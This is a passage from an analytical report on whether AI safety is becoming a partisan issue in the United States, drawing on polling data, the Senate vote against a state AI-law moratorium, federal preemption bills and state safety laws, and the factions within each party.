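Whether a gap between the parties puts them on opposite sides depends on overall support for the policy. Suppose the two parties are equal in size, and 60 percent of their supporters combined want required safety reviews. A 12-point gap then means that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans want them, a majority of each. If overall support were 52 percent, the same gap would mean 58 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans, and a reporter could truthfully write that the parties disagree. With a 12-point gap, both parties have majorities in favor whenever overall support is above 56 percent.

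In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, majorities of Democrats and Republicans sometimes agreed despite a sizable gap between the parties. Sixty-eight percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, a 13-point gap. The gap was 16 points on whether AI is bad for society, with 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans saying it was. The gap on extinction was also 16 points, but most people in both parties did not rate that risk as high.

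Republican and Democratic voters differ more over the importance of climate policy, an established partisan issue, than over the importance of AI. Among registered voters in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 66 percent of Democratic voters and 15 percent of Republican voters called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, a gap of 51 points. For AI, the figures were 54 and 34 percent, a gap of 20 points. These figures measure how important voters consider an issue rather than what they want done about it, so the 51-point gap on climate is not directly comparable to the 12-point gap on safety reviews.

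A randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen Republican would give the same answer to Politico's question about 52 percent of the time. They would both choose to stop with probability 0.66 × 0.55 and both choose to continue with probability 0.34 × 0.45. The table repeats this calculation for other questions, treating everyone who didn't give the stated answer as one group.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | A Democrat and a Republican agree | Two Republicans agree | Two Democrats agree |
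|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico: would stop building AI on signs that it could destroy humanity | 66% | 55% | 52% | 51% | 55% |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 52% | 50% | 65% |
| Pew: AI is very important to my vote | 54% | 34% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Pew: environment and climate policy is very important to my vote | 66% | 15% | 39% | 75% | 55% |

On the two questions about AI policy and development, a Republican is about as likely to agree with a random Democrat as with another Republican, so AI fits the definition of a cross-cutting issue quite well among Republicans. Democrats are more united about regulation. On climate, by contrast, Republicans agree with one another three-quarters of the time and with Democrats much less often.

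The gap also depends on which older partisan dispute a question raises. When ABC/Post/Ipsos asked whether AI would increase economic inequality, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk, a gap nearly twice as large as the one on extinction. Democrats and Republicans had argued about inequality for generations, so many respondents already had an answer. In AP-NORC's October results, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to environmental harm. If the AI safety debate becomes mainly about inequality or China, we should expect voters to divide more sharply.

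### The gap changed direction

Pew has asked the same question repeatedly, so its results can show a trend that polls with different wording can't. The table gives the share in each party who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | President | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Biden | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | Biden | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 |
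| 2023 | Biden | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | Biden | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | Trump | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | Trump | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

The gap has widened since 2025, but it is still half as large as in 2021 and is now in the opposite direction. Pew's question on jobs shows a similar reversal. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By 2026, the Democratic share had risen 17 points, while the Republican share had barely changed.

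Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, concern about AI rose by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. The parties then diverged, mostly because liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in either party. We would expect roughly this pattern if people who follow politics closely were picking up party cues.

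The reversal coincided with Trump's return to the White House, and people may worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of it. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points under Biden, and the technology executives' alliance with Trump could have alarmed Democrats by itself. The series covers only one change of president, so nobody can separate these causes. If Democratic concern falls under the next Democratic president, the first explanation will be much more convincing.

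Some of the change may also come from people switching parties. A Republican who fears AI and becomes a Democrat raises the Democratic figure and lowers the Republican one, although nobody's opinion of AI has changed. We would expect some of this from Saunders's account of partisan sorting. Researchers could measure it by following the same people over several years and comparing changes in their party with changes in their concern about AI.

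### Party cues and question wording

An experiment would be better evidence about party cues than a trend. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that Trump opposes a safety rule and Democratic leaders support it, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone the same question. If Republicans and Democrats disagreed much more in the group that was told, the cue would have caused the difference.

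Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a different experiment that helps show what people prefer without such cues. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, and asked them to choose from pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in workplaces, policing and war. The rules varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose safety-first rules 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first rules, and this preference was particularly strong in the United States, Germany and Britain. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies.

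Political ideology had no detectable effect on support for regulation or on the kind of rules people preferred, while people who saw AI as risky leaned more strongly toward safety. This is some of the best evidence against calling AI safety a partisan issue. But the ideology result combines seven countries, where left and right mean different things, and ideology isn't the same as party membership. None of the proposals came from Trump or the Democrats, so American voters who agree on a rule may divide once they learn who supports it.

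Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and came out against guardrails in September 2026. But in an AP-NORC poll released the following month, about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Many of them either hadn't noticed his position or disagreed with it.

Voters also seemed unsure which party was better on the issue. AP-NORC found that few Americans gave either party an advantage in handling AI, and Republicans led by only 42 to 40 in September's Times/Siena poll. By contrast, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, based on a Hart Research exit poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power. Climate Power had an interest in showing that its issue helped Democrats, and the poll covered battlegrounds after a heavy advertising campaign. The result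 may show that Democrats had persuaded those voters to associate them with opposition to data centers, but it isn't evidence that voters nationwide associated them with AI safety.

Support for restricting data centers also appears to depend on how the question is worded. In the Times/Siena poll, 38 percent of voters supported a total ban on further construction, while 56 percent favored limits. When Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, asked about a national moratorium, 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans backed it, according to Penta. Much of the difference might be because "moratorium" sounds more temporary than "ban." Location appears to matter too. Trump's voters were evenly divided about data centers in general, but Republican voters in Pew's October survey disliked leaders who supported building them nearby, by 44 percent to 14. Comparing different polls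 provides weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly varied one word.

### Do voters care enough to vote on it?

How important AI appears to be to voters depends even more on the question pollsters ask. Late in the 2026 campaign, a pollster could accurately report either that fewer than 1 in 200 voters cared most about AI or that most voters considered it when deciding how to vote.

Four days before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected polls in which few people named AI as the top issue. In October's Times/Siena poll, under 0.5 percent named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3 percent picked AI as the most important problem facing the country. An NBC News poll released before the election found that 3 percent chose AI data centers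 as the top issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

The Times and Siena let people answer in their own words, so respondents had to think of AI themselves and put it ahead of everything else. Someone who fears that AI will take her job may well say "jobs" or "the economy", which a pollster won't count as AI. People are more likely to choose AI when it is listed as an option, which probably explains part of the difference between 0.5 and 3 percent. The Reuters/Ipsos question was also about the country's problems, and people can consider something a national problem without basing their vote on it.

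Pollsters get much higher numbers when they ask about each issue separately, which lets a voter call all of them important. In Pew's October survey, 44 percent of voters called AI very important to their vote. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an October AP-NORC poll in which about four in ten respondents wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, though about eight in ten said the same of lowering living costs.

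The 44 percent in Pew's survey and the 3 percent in Reuters/Ipsos's are compatible. Pew's percentages for its 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. If each voter had to choose one of those eight at random, about 5 percent (44 ÷ 8.23) would choose AI. Real voters would choose the economy more often than chance would predict, so AI's share should be somewhat lower.

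The highest figure, 56 percent, comes from an NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same result as about "AI and data centers". NBC named the issue for people who had just voted after months of advertisements, so some may have chosen a candidate for other reasons and then agreed that data centers mattered too. The 23 percent is a better guide to strong feeling than the 56 percent, but even that probably reflects concern about electricity bills more than about loss of control over AI.

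Reason's Christian Britschgi, who defends data centers, argues that the skeptics read the polls too narrowly. Voters mainly blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, so some of the people who named the cost of living were also complaining about data centers. He acknowledges contrary evidence that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to try the issue.

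Hashim and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that AI wasn't the main issue but contributed to voters' worries about corruption, jobs and bills. They also point out that a small group of voters who care intensely about an issue can matter, as with abortion or guns. If 0.5 percent of the electorate switched from one party to the other over AI, the margin would move by one percentage point, enough to decide a close race. But many people who care most about AI would have voted for the same party anyway, so the real effect must be smaller.

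In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people online and found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Pew's 20-point gap in importance suggests that Democrats could win or mobilize more voters with the issue than Republicans could.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll didn't want a new data center in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

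## Why did the Senate reject a ban on state AI laws by 99 to 1 while Congress was dividing by party?

The Senate's vote and the party divide in Congress are compatible because they concern different questions. In July 2025, senators decided whether to keep one provision of a budget bill after the provision's author had given up on it. The NOTUS survey a year later measured what members of Congress said about AI in general.

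### The task force of 2024

In February 2024, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created a task force on AI with twelve members from each party. The members came from 20 committees (DLA Piper, 2024). Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. In December the task force published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations, and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that "all 24 of us co-sponsored" them.

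They probably agreed more easily because they weren't voting on binding rules. According to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, the report favored light regulation and a "flexible sectoral" approach, in which rules for AI differ by field. The report also covered preemption, but the members presented their proposals as a tool for Congress rather than the final word, according to Baker McKenzie's *Bipartisan House Task Force on AI releases report with AI innovation principles*. The state legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed had also agreed more about whether to regulate than about how.

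### The ten-year ban

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget reconciliation bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass the ban without any Democratic votes.

The House passed the ban. Senate rules generally limit reconciliation bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied his version to federal broadband grants. A state that enforced its own AI laws would risk losing the money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David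 Sacks and Michael Kratsios, both White House technology advisers, also supported it.

Some Republican senators objected that their own states had useful AI laws, and they disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). The Markup (2025) adds that a handful of Republicans worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed the ban. They could do so without having a view on AI, because the ban would have taken away some of their power to write, sign and enforce state laws.

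Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued that the Senate's text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it would have cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of state law. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the ban would have applied to states that wanted a share of half a billion dollars in federal funding for AI infrastructure.

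Critics thought the exemptions would do little to protect state laws. According to PBS, they said a state still couldn't enforce a rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A child safety law that qualified for an exemption might therefore lose it if AI companies found the law expensive to obey.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, June 30. She told MeriTalk that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in offering an amendment to remove the ban. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, supported them.

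Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. PBS points out that he didn't mention the Republican state officials who had also opposed it. He presented the defeat as the Democrats' doing, although Republicans had made it possible.

The Senate voted on the ban shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during an all-night session with at least 45 votes on the budget bill. Cruz voted to remove his own ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

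### Four Republicans were enough

An amendment to remove the ban needed 51 votes if every senator voted. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus opposed the ban, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it, but 52 Republicans voted against it. The roll call doesn't show how many of them objected strongly, which could be anywhere from four to all 52.

After Blackburn changed sides, the other Republicans could see that the ban would probably lose. A senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and given a future opponent material for an attack ad about deepfakes or children. Cruz had championed the ban for weeks, so his vote to remove it can't have reflected a sincere belief that states should regulate AI. Other Republicans presumably made the same calculation.

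*US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) reports that the amended ban had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. If she had stayed, the Senate might have passed a five-year ban by a vote or two, and people would now cite the same senators as evidence of a party split. But *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes even the reduced version as unpopular, so it might have failed anyway. Republicans were still voting as a party. *Senate strikes AI regulation ban from budget bill* records that the Senate passed the whole budget bill by 51 to 50 around noon the same day.

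The amendment's sponsors also had different reasons, and neither of the two leading sponsors, Blackburn and Cantwell, ruled out preemption. Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's safety and online privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles, and hoped the vote would help Congress write a national framework. Neither was talking about AI causing mass death or escaping human control.

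Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, call Congress "essentially unanimous" in defeating the ban. The count supports them, but senators agreed only that they didn't want their names on this ban. They still disagreed about regulating AI. Even though Trump's technology advisers and some of the country's richest companies wanted the ban, no Republican seeking re-election voted to keep it after the compromise failed.

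### The NOTUS survey

For the NOTUS survey, published in June 2026, Mathur used members' AI bills as well as their public statements. She classified 256 members, a little under half of Congress, as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. In each party, less than 15 percent took the opposite view.

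We can compare this with voters by repeating the calculation from the polls on AI and climate. Suppose 60 percent of the Democrats and 15 percent of the Republicans are critical.

| Group and question | A Democrat and a Republican agree | Two Republicans agree | Two Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress: critical of AI | 43% | 75% | 52% |
| Voters: government has done too little to regulate AI | 52% | 50% | 65% |
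| Voters: climate policy is very important to my vote | 39% | 75% | 55% |

By this measure, the members Mathur classified divide over AI about as sharply as voters divide over the importance of climate policy. A Republican member is much more likely to agree with another Republican than with a Democrat, which isn't true of Republican voters on AI regulation. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the gap between politicians and voters is probably too large to be explained by wording alone.

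Mathur acknowledges that her method was subjective. She mentions no second person sorting the members independently, so it's unclear how often another reader would have disagreed with her. She also left out members who had said too little to classify. If strong partisans talk about AI more than their colleagues do, her results exaggerate the divide.

The party totals also contain a small error. The 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255, not 256. One missing member would change either party's percentages by less than a point.

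The members' own corrections matter more. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether she had categorized them correctly, and she received ten interviews and 38 written statements. Staff for many Democrats objected to the word "critical". Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in that category, which would have made the critical share about 69 percent. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects might lead to "a revolution". After Mathur wrote to him, he sent a statement praising innovation before listing his concerns, and she moved him to "mixed".

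It is hard to say which classification of Min was better, because a politician knows his own opinions but may adjust how he describes them for the article's readers. Only one Republican's office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Republicans seemed comfortable being known as the pro-AI party, while many Democrats hadn't decided to be the anti-AI party, and Mathur suspects that campaign money is part of the reason.

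Her categories are also much broader than AI safety. She likely counted Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, as positive because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. She likely counted Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, as critical because he feared that the executive branch would use AI to violate privacy. Neither position concerns extinction. A senator could want more power plants and also want the government to test whether new models can help build biological weapons, and no Republican Mathur interviewed said there should be no regulation at all. But Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", and he would presumably object to a rule about catastrophic risk as much as to any other.

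Mathur did the survey only once, so it can't establish that Congress has become more partisan. The evidence for that is members' memories and what they did with later bills. Seth Magaziner, the Rhode Island Democrat who remembered bipartisan cooperation on AI, told her that this cooperation suffered when Trump took a "hands-off approach" at the start of his term. That would fit with members taking cues from their party's leader, but as a Democrat, Magaziner has a reason to blame Trump.

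### Preemption after the vote

In November 2025, less than five months after the Senate's vote, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This is further evidence that many of the 52 Republican votes were tactical.

On December 11, Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, much as in Cruz's plan. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and the loss of money. Even this went beyond the president's powers, argued Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy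 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Sanders and Schneier thought the order had set the divisions for the midterm elections, because every Republican candidate now had to decide whether to agree with the president.

The pressure may have worked in Colorado, which had passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement. Butler's group said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

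The next serious attempt in Congress came from both parties. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

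Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. It also offered more in exchange. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The table compares the proposals, including the version Trahan outlined in November.

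| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules on AI in return |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | None |
| Blackburn and Cruz's compromise, June 2025 | The same with some exemptions, for five years, in states that wanted the federal money | None |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Published safety plans, with fines |
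| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers to disclose risks, hire auditors and report incidents | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | The same, with more disclosure |

Each preemption proposal was narrower than the last, and from June 2026 the sponsors offered something in return. This made the decision harder for advocates who would have opposed Cruz's ban under any circumstances. No state can order a company to stop developing a model nationwide, so a federal emergency power could be worth more than several state disclosure laws. But a secretary of commerce who disliked regulation might never use that power, and the state laws would already be gone.

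AI safety groups mostly opposed the June draft because of preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said it did too little to justify overriding the states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter on June 16 opposing the three-year freeze.

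This dispute doesn't fit the partisan description well. Three Republicans and three Democrats in Congress wrote the draft, and state lawmakers from Utah Republicans to Vermont Democrats worried about losing the power to legislate. But bipartisan support in Congress was limited. By November the FRONTIER Act had eleven cosponsors across both parties, out of 435 voting House members.

In September Congress was still far from agreement, in large part because Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) found that a few senators were still trying to pass legislation before the election.

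### How state legislators voted

State legislatures are a better test of partisanship on AI safety itself, because several have voted on bills specifically about catastrophic risks from the largest models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all became law under Democratic governors. Fiefia, a Republican, introduced a similar bill, HB 286, in Utah, a Republican state.

| Bill | Sponsors | Votes | Known about Republican votes | Result |
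|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, early text, May 2025 | Democrats | Senate 37–0 | All ten senators in favor | Amended |
| California SB 53, final text, September 2025 | Democrats | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | At most seven of 20 Assembly members and eight of ten senators opposed | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Democrats | Senate nearly unanimous | Most senators in favor | Signed |
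| Illinois SB 315, May 2026 | Democrats | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | At least 12 of 19 senators and 32 of 40 House members in favor | Signed |
| Utah HB 286, early 2026 | Republican | House committee, no dissent | Committee members in favor | Died in the Senate |

At least 32 of the 110 yes votes in the Illinois House must have come from Republicans, because Democrats held only 78 of the 118 seats. The totals in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) give only an upper limit on Republican opposition to the final California bill, because some of the votes against could have come from Democrats and some legislators didn't vote.

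California's Republicans probably became less supportive of SB 53 as it became more demanding. The version that the state Senate passed unanimously in May mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing center. Over the summer Scott Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans, and eight senators voted against the amended bill. Even SB 1047, the stricter bill that SB 53 replaced, had passed the state Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 15, and Republicans did not vote against it as a bloc.

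Illinois suggests that Republicans will sometimes accept strong rules. Its law requires an independent audit every year, which neither California's nor New York's does, and no Republican in the state House voted against it. One likely reason is that the sponsors negotiated. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* describes amendments that addressed the concerns of Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others by clarifying who could be an auditor, protecting companies' secrets and ruling out lawsuits by private citizens.

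OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected to the audits. With the two most prominent AI companies in favor, a Republican could vote yes without seeming hostile to business. This supports the view that AI safety is a conflict within Silicon Valley, but we can't tell from one law how much the companies' support mattered and how much the amendments did.

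Republicans in Illinois, California and New York also risked little by voting yes. Democrats could pass these bills without them, so a Republican who supported one wasn't responsible for the outcome and might win a concession. In Utah, Republicans controlled the legislature, so their votes determined whether a bill passed.

Fiefia's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state Senate.

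This looks very much like a party cue to the people who could act on it. State Republicans with no obvious objection to an AI safety bill heard from a Republican White House and let it die. But this is only one bill, and many bills that pass a committee easily never become law. Fiefia didn't suffer politically for the bill either. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI.

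By July 2026 the three state laws were having some of the effect of a national one. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York made up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to myMotherLode's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The Illinois House had passed the bill with no votes against it, but at the signing Governor JB Pritzker used it to criticize Republicans in Washington, saying that Congress and the president hadn't acted because many of them were "captive to special interests".

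### After the election

The election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, which changed what Trahan could ask for. On November 19 she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1 and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. If she does, the most important bipartisan AI safety bill in Congress will become a Democratic one.

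The technology industry gets much less from a floor. Its main argument for preemption is that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules, and a floor lets every state add its own. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a debate on December 1 that the question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on the association's guess about adoption.

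At the same debate, Fiefia said states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He and Trahan's critics all oppose the June draft, but they agree on less than it might seem. A federal law that covered only catastrophic risk might satisfy him, while an advocate who expects Congress to do little would still want California and Illinois to have their own laws. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature in its next session without waiting for Congress.

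Members of the two parties still worked together on narrower subjects. Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, started a House caucus on AI safety and innovation with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and more than two dozen members joined. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy sponsored a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Johnson and Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, after a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy. Concern about China probably explains support for the chip limits better than concern about loss of control of AI does.

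More demanding bills had mostly Democratic sponsors. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in such a ban, but the lawmakers it names behind the bill are Sanders, Casar and another Democrat, Ro Khanna.

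Democrats can't pass any of this alone. With 56 senators, they need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Even if all 56 Democratic senators and all 259 Democratic representatives vote yes, that requires 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

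## What divides each party from within?

Each party contains people who favor strict limits on AI and people who favor very few. Their reasons differ so much that allies on one bill can easily be opponents on the next. Democrats will need to agree on what they want from AI legislation in 2027, as well as find Republican votes for it.

### Two maps of the factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people fighting over AI into six groups. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, a sister organization of Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns.

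In her account, the tech right believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects established companies and helps China. The AI safety faction thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules that both parties support. AI populists object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself, and they want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. MAGA populists, who largely match the populist right, include Republican candidates whom super PACs on both sides courted, and conservative voters who turned against data centers. The AI ethics faction, which usually means critics of present harms such as biased algorithms, has influence but spends nothing on campaigns. Pragmatists work on the text of bills.

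Gage's November edition describes the factions largely through their campaign money, so readers can easily underrate those without rich donors. MAGA populists, for example, may well have more voters than the AI safety faction. She also has no separate category for national security conservatives, who support AI but oppose selling advanced chips to China.

Her label for Alliance for a Better Future is also questionable. She calls it a "pro-AI" group and says it spent money on Republican Senate candidates as an ally of the tech right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the same group as socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn, who compares unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. A group can fear AI and still support the same Republicans as Andreessen, so its alliances don't reliably show what it believes about AI.

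Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, charts economic views on the horizontal axis, from redistribution to free markets, and social views on the vertical axis, from liberal at the top to conservative at the bottom. In 1960 the line separating the parties was almost vertical, because they mainly disagreed about economics. By 2024 it had turned about 90 degrees, with educated social liberals above it and populists and conservatives below. Saunders draws AI as a second line, at right angles to the 2024 line, that cuts each party in half. He warns that the angles are approximations, not statistical estimates.

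| | Against AI, or wary of it | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Lina Khan, the auto workers' and service employees' unions | LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Gavin Newsom, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Elon Musk, Vice President JD Vance |

The chart describes attitudes to the technology industry better than attitudes to AI safety. Bores co-sponsored New York's safety law, yet he is in the "for" column. Musk and Andreessen share a quadrant, although they took opposite sides on SB 1047. Saunders himself finds no quadrant that fits Anthropic. A third axis, for how seriously someone takes catastrophic risk, would separate these people. Gage separates them more simply by giving AI safety its own faction, but she explains less about why Hawley and Warren, who both attack the industry,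 belong to different parties.

### What Republicans disagree about

Conservatives generally want small government, distrust technology companies, and want to keep jobs in America and stay ahead of foreign rivals. Leicht points out in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that these commitments conflict on AI. A strict rule on chatbots, for example, restrains a company that conservatives distrust but gives more power to a government agency.

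The tech right wants preemption, rapid construction of data centers and few rules. It shares the accelerationists' hopes for AI and fears that any hesitation will let China win. The American Conservative describes it as the smallest Republican camp, but with plenty of money and the best positions in the administration. Leicht argues that the tech right gave Trump's coalition money rather than voters in important states, so it could ask for policies that few voters cared about, whereas the Christian right could make more public demands. If he is right, the tech right should lose influence as voters come to care more about AI.

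The populist right wants to limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data centers. Hawley has made opposition to AI increasingly central to his politics, and more conventional Republicans such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah share some of his concerns. Many of these conservatives remember factory towns that lost jobs to globalization and expect AI to do the same faster. Some draw on Christian social teaching, including the pope's recent encyclical on AI. Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technologists rule everyone else.

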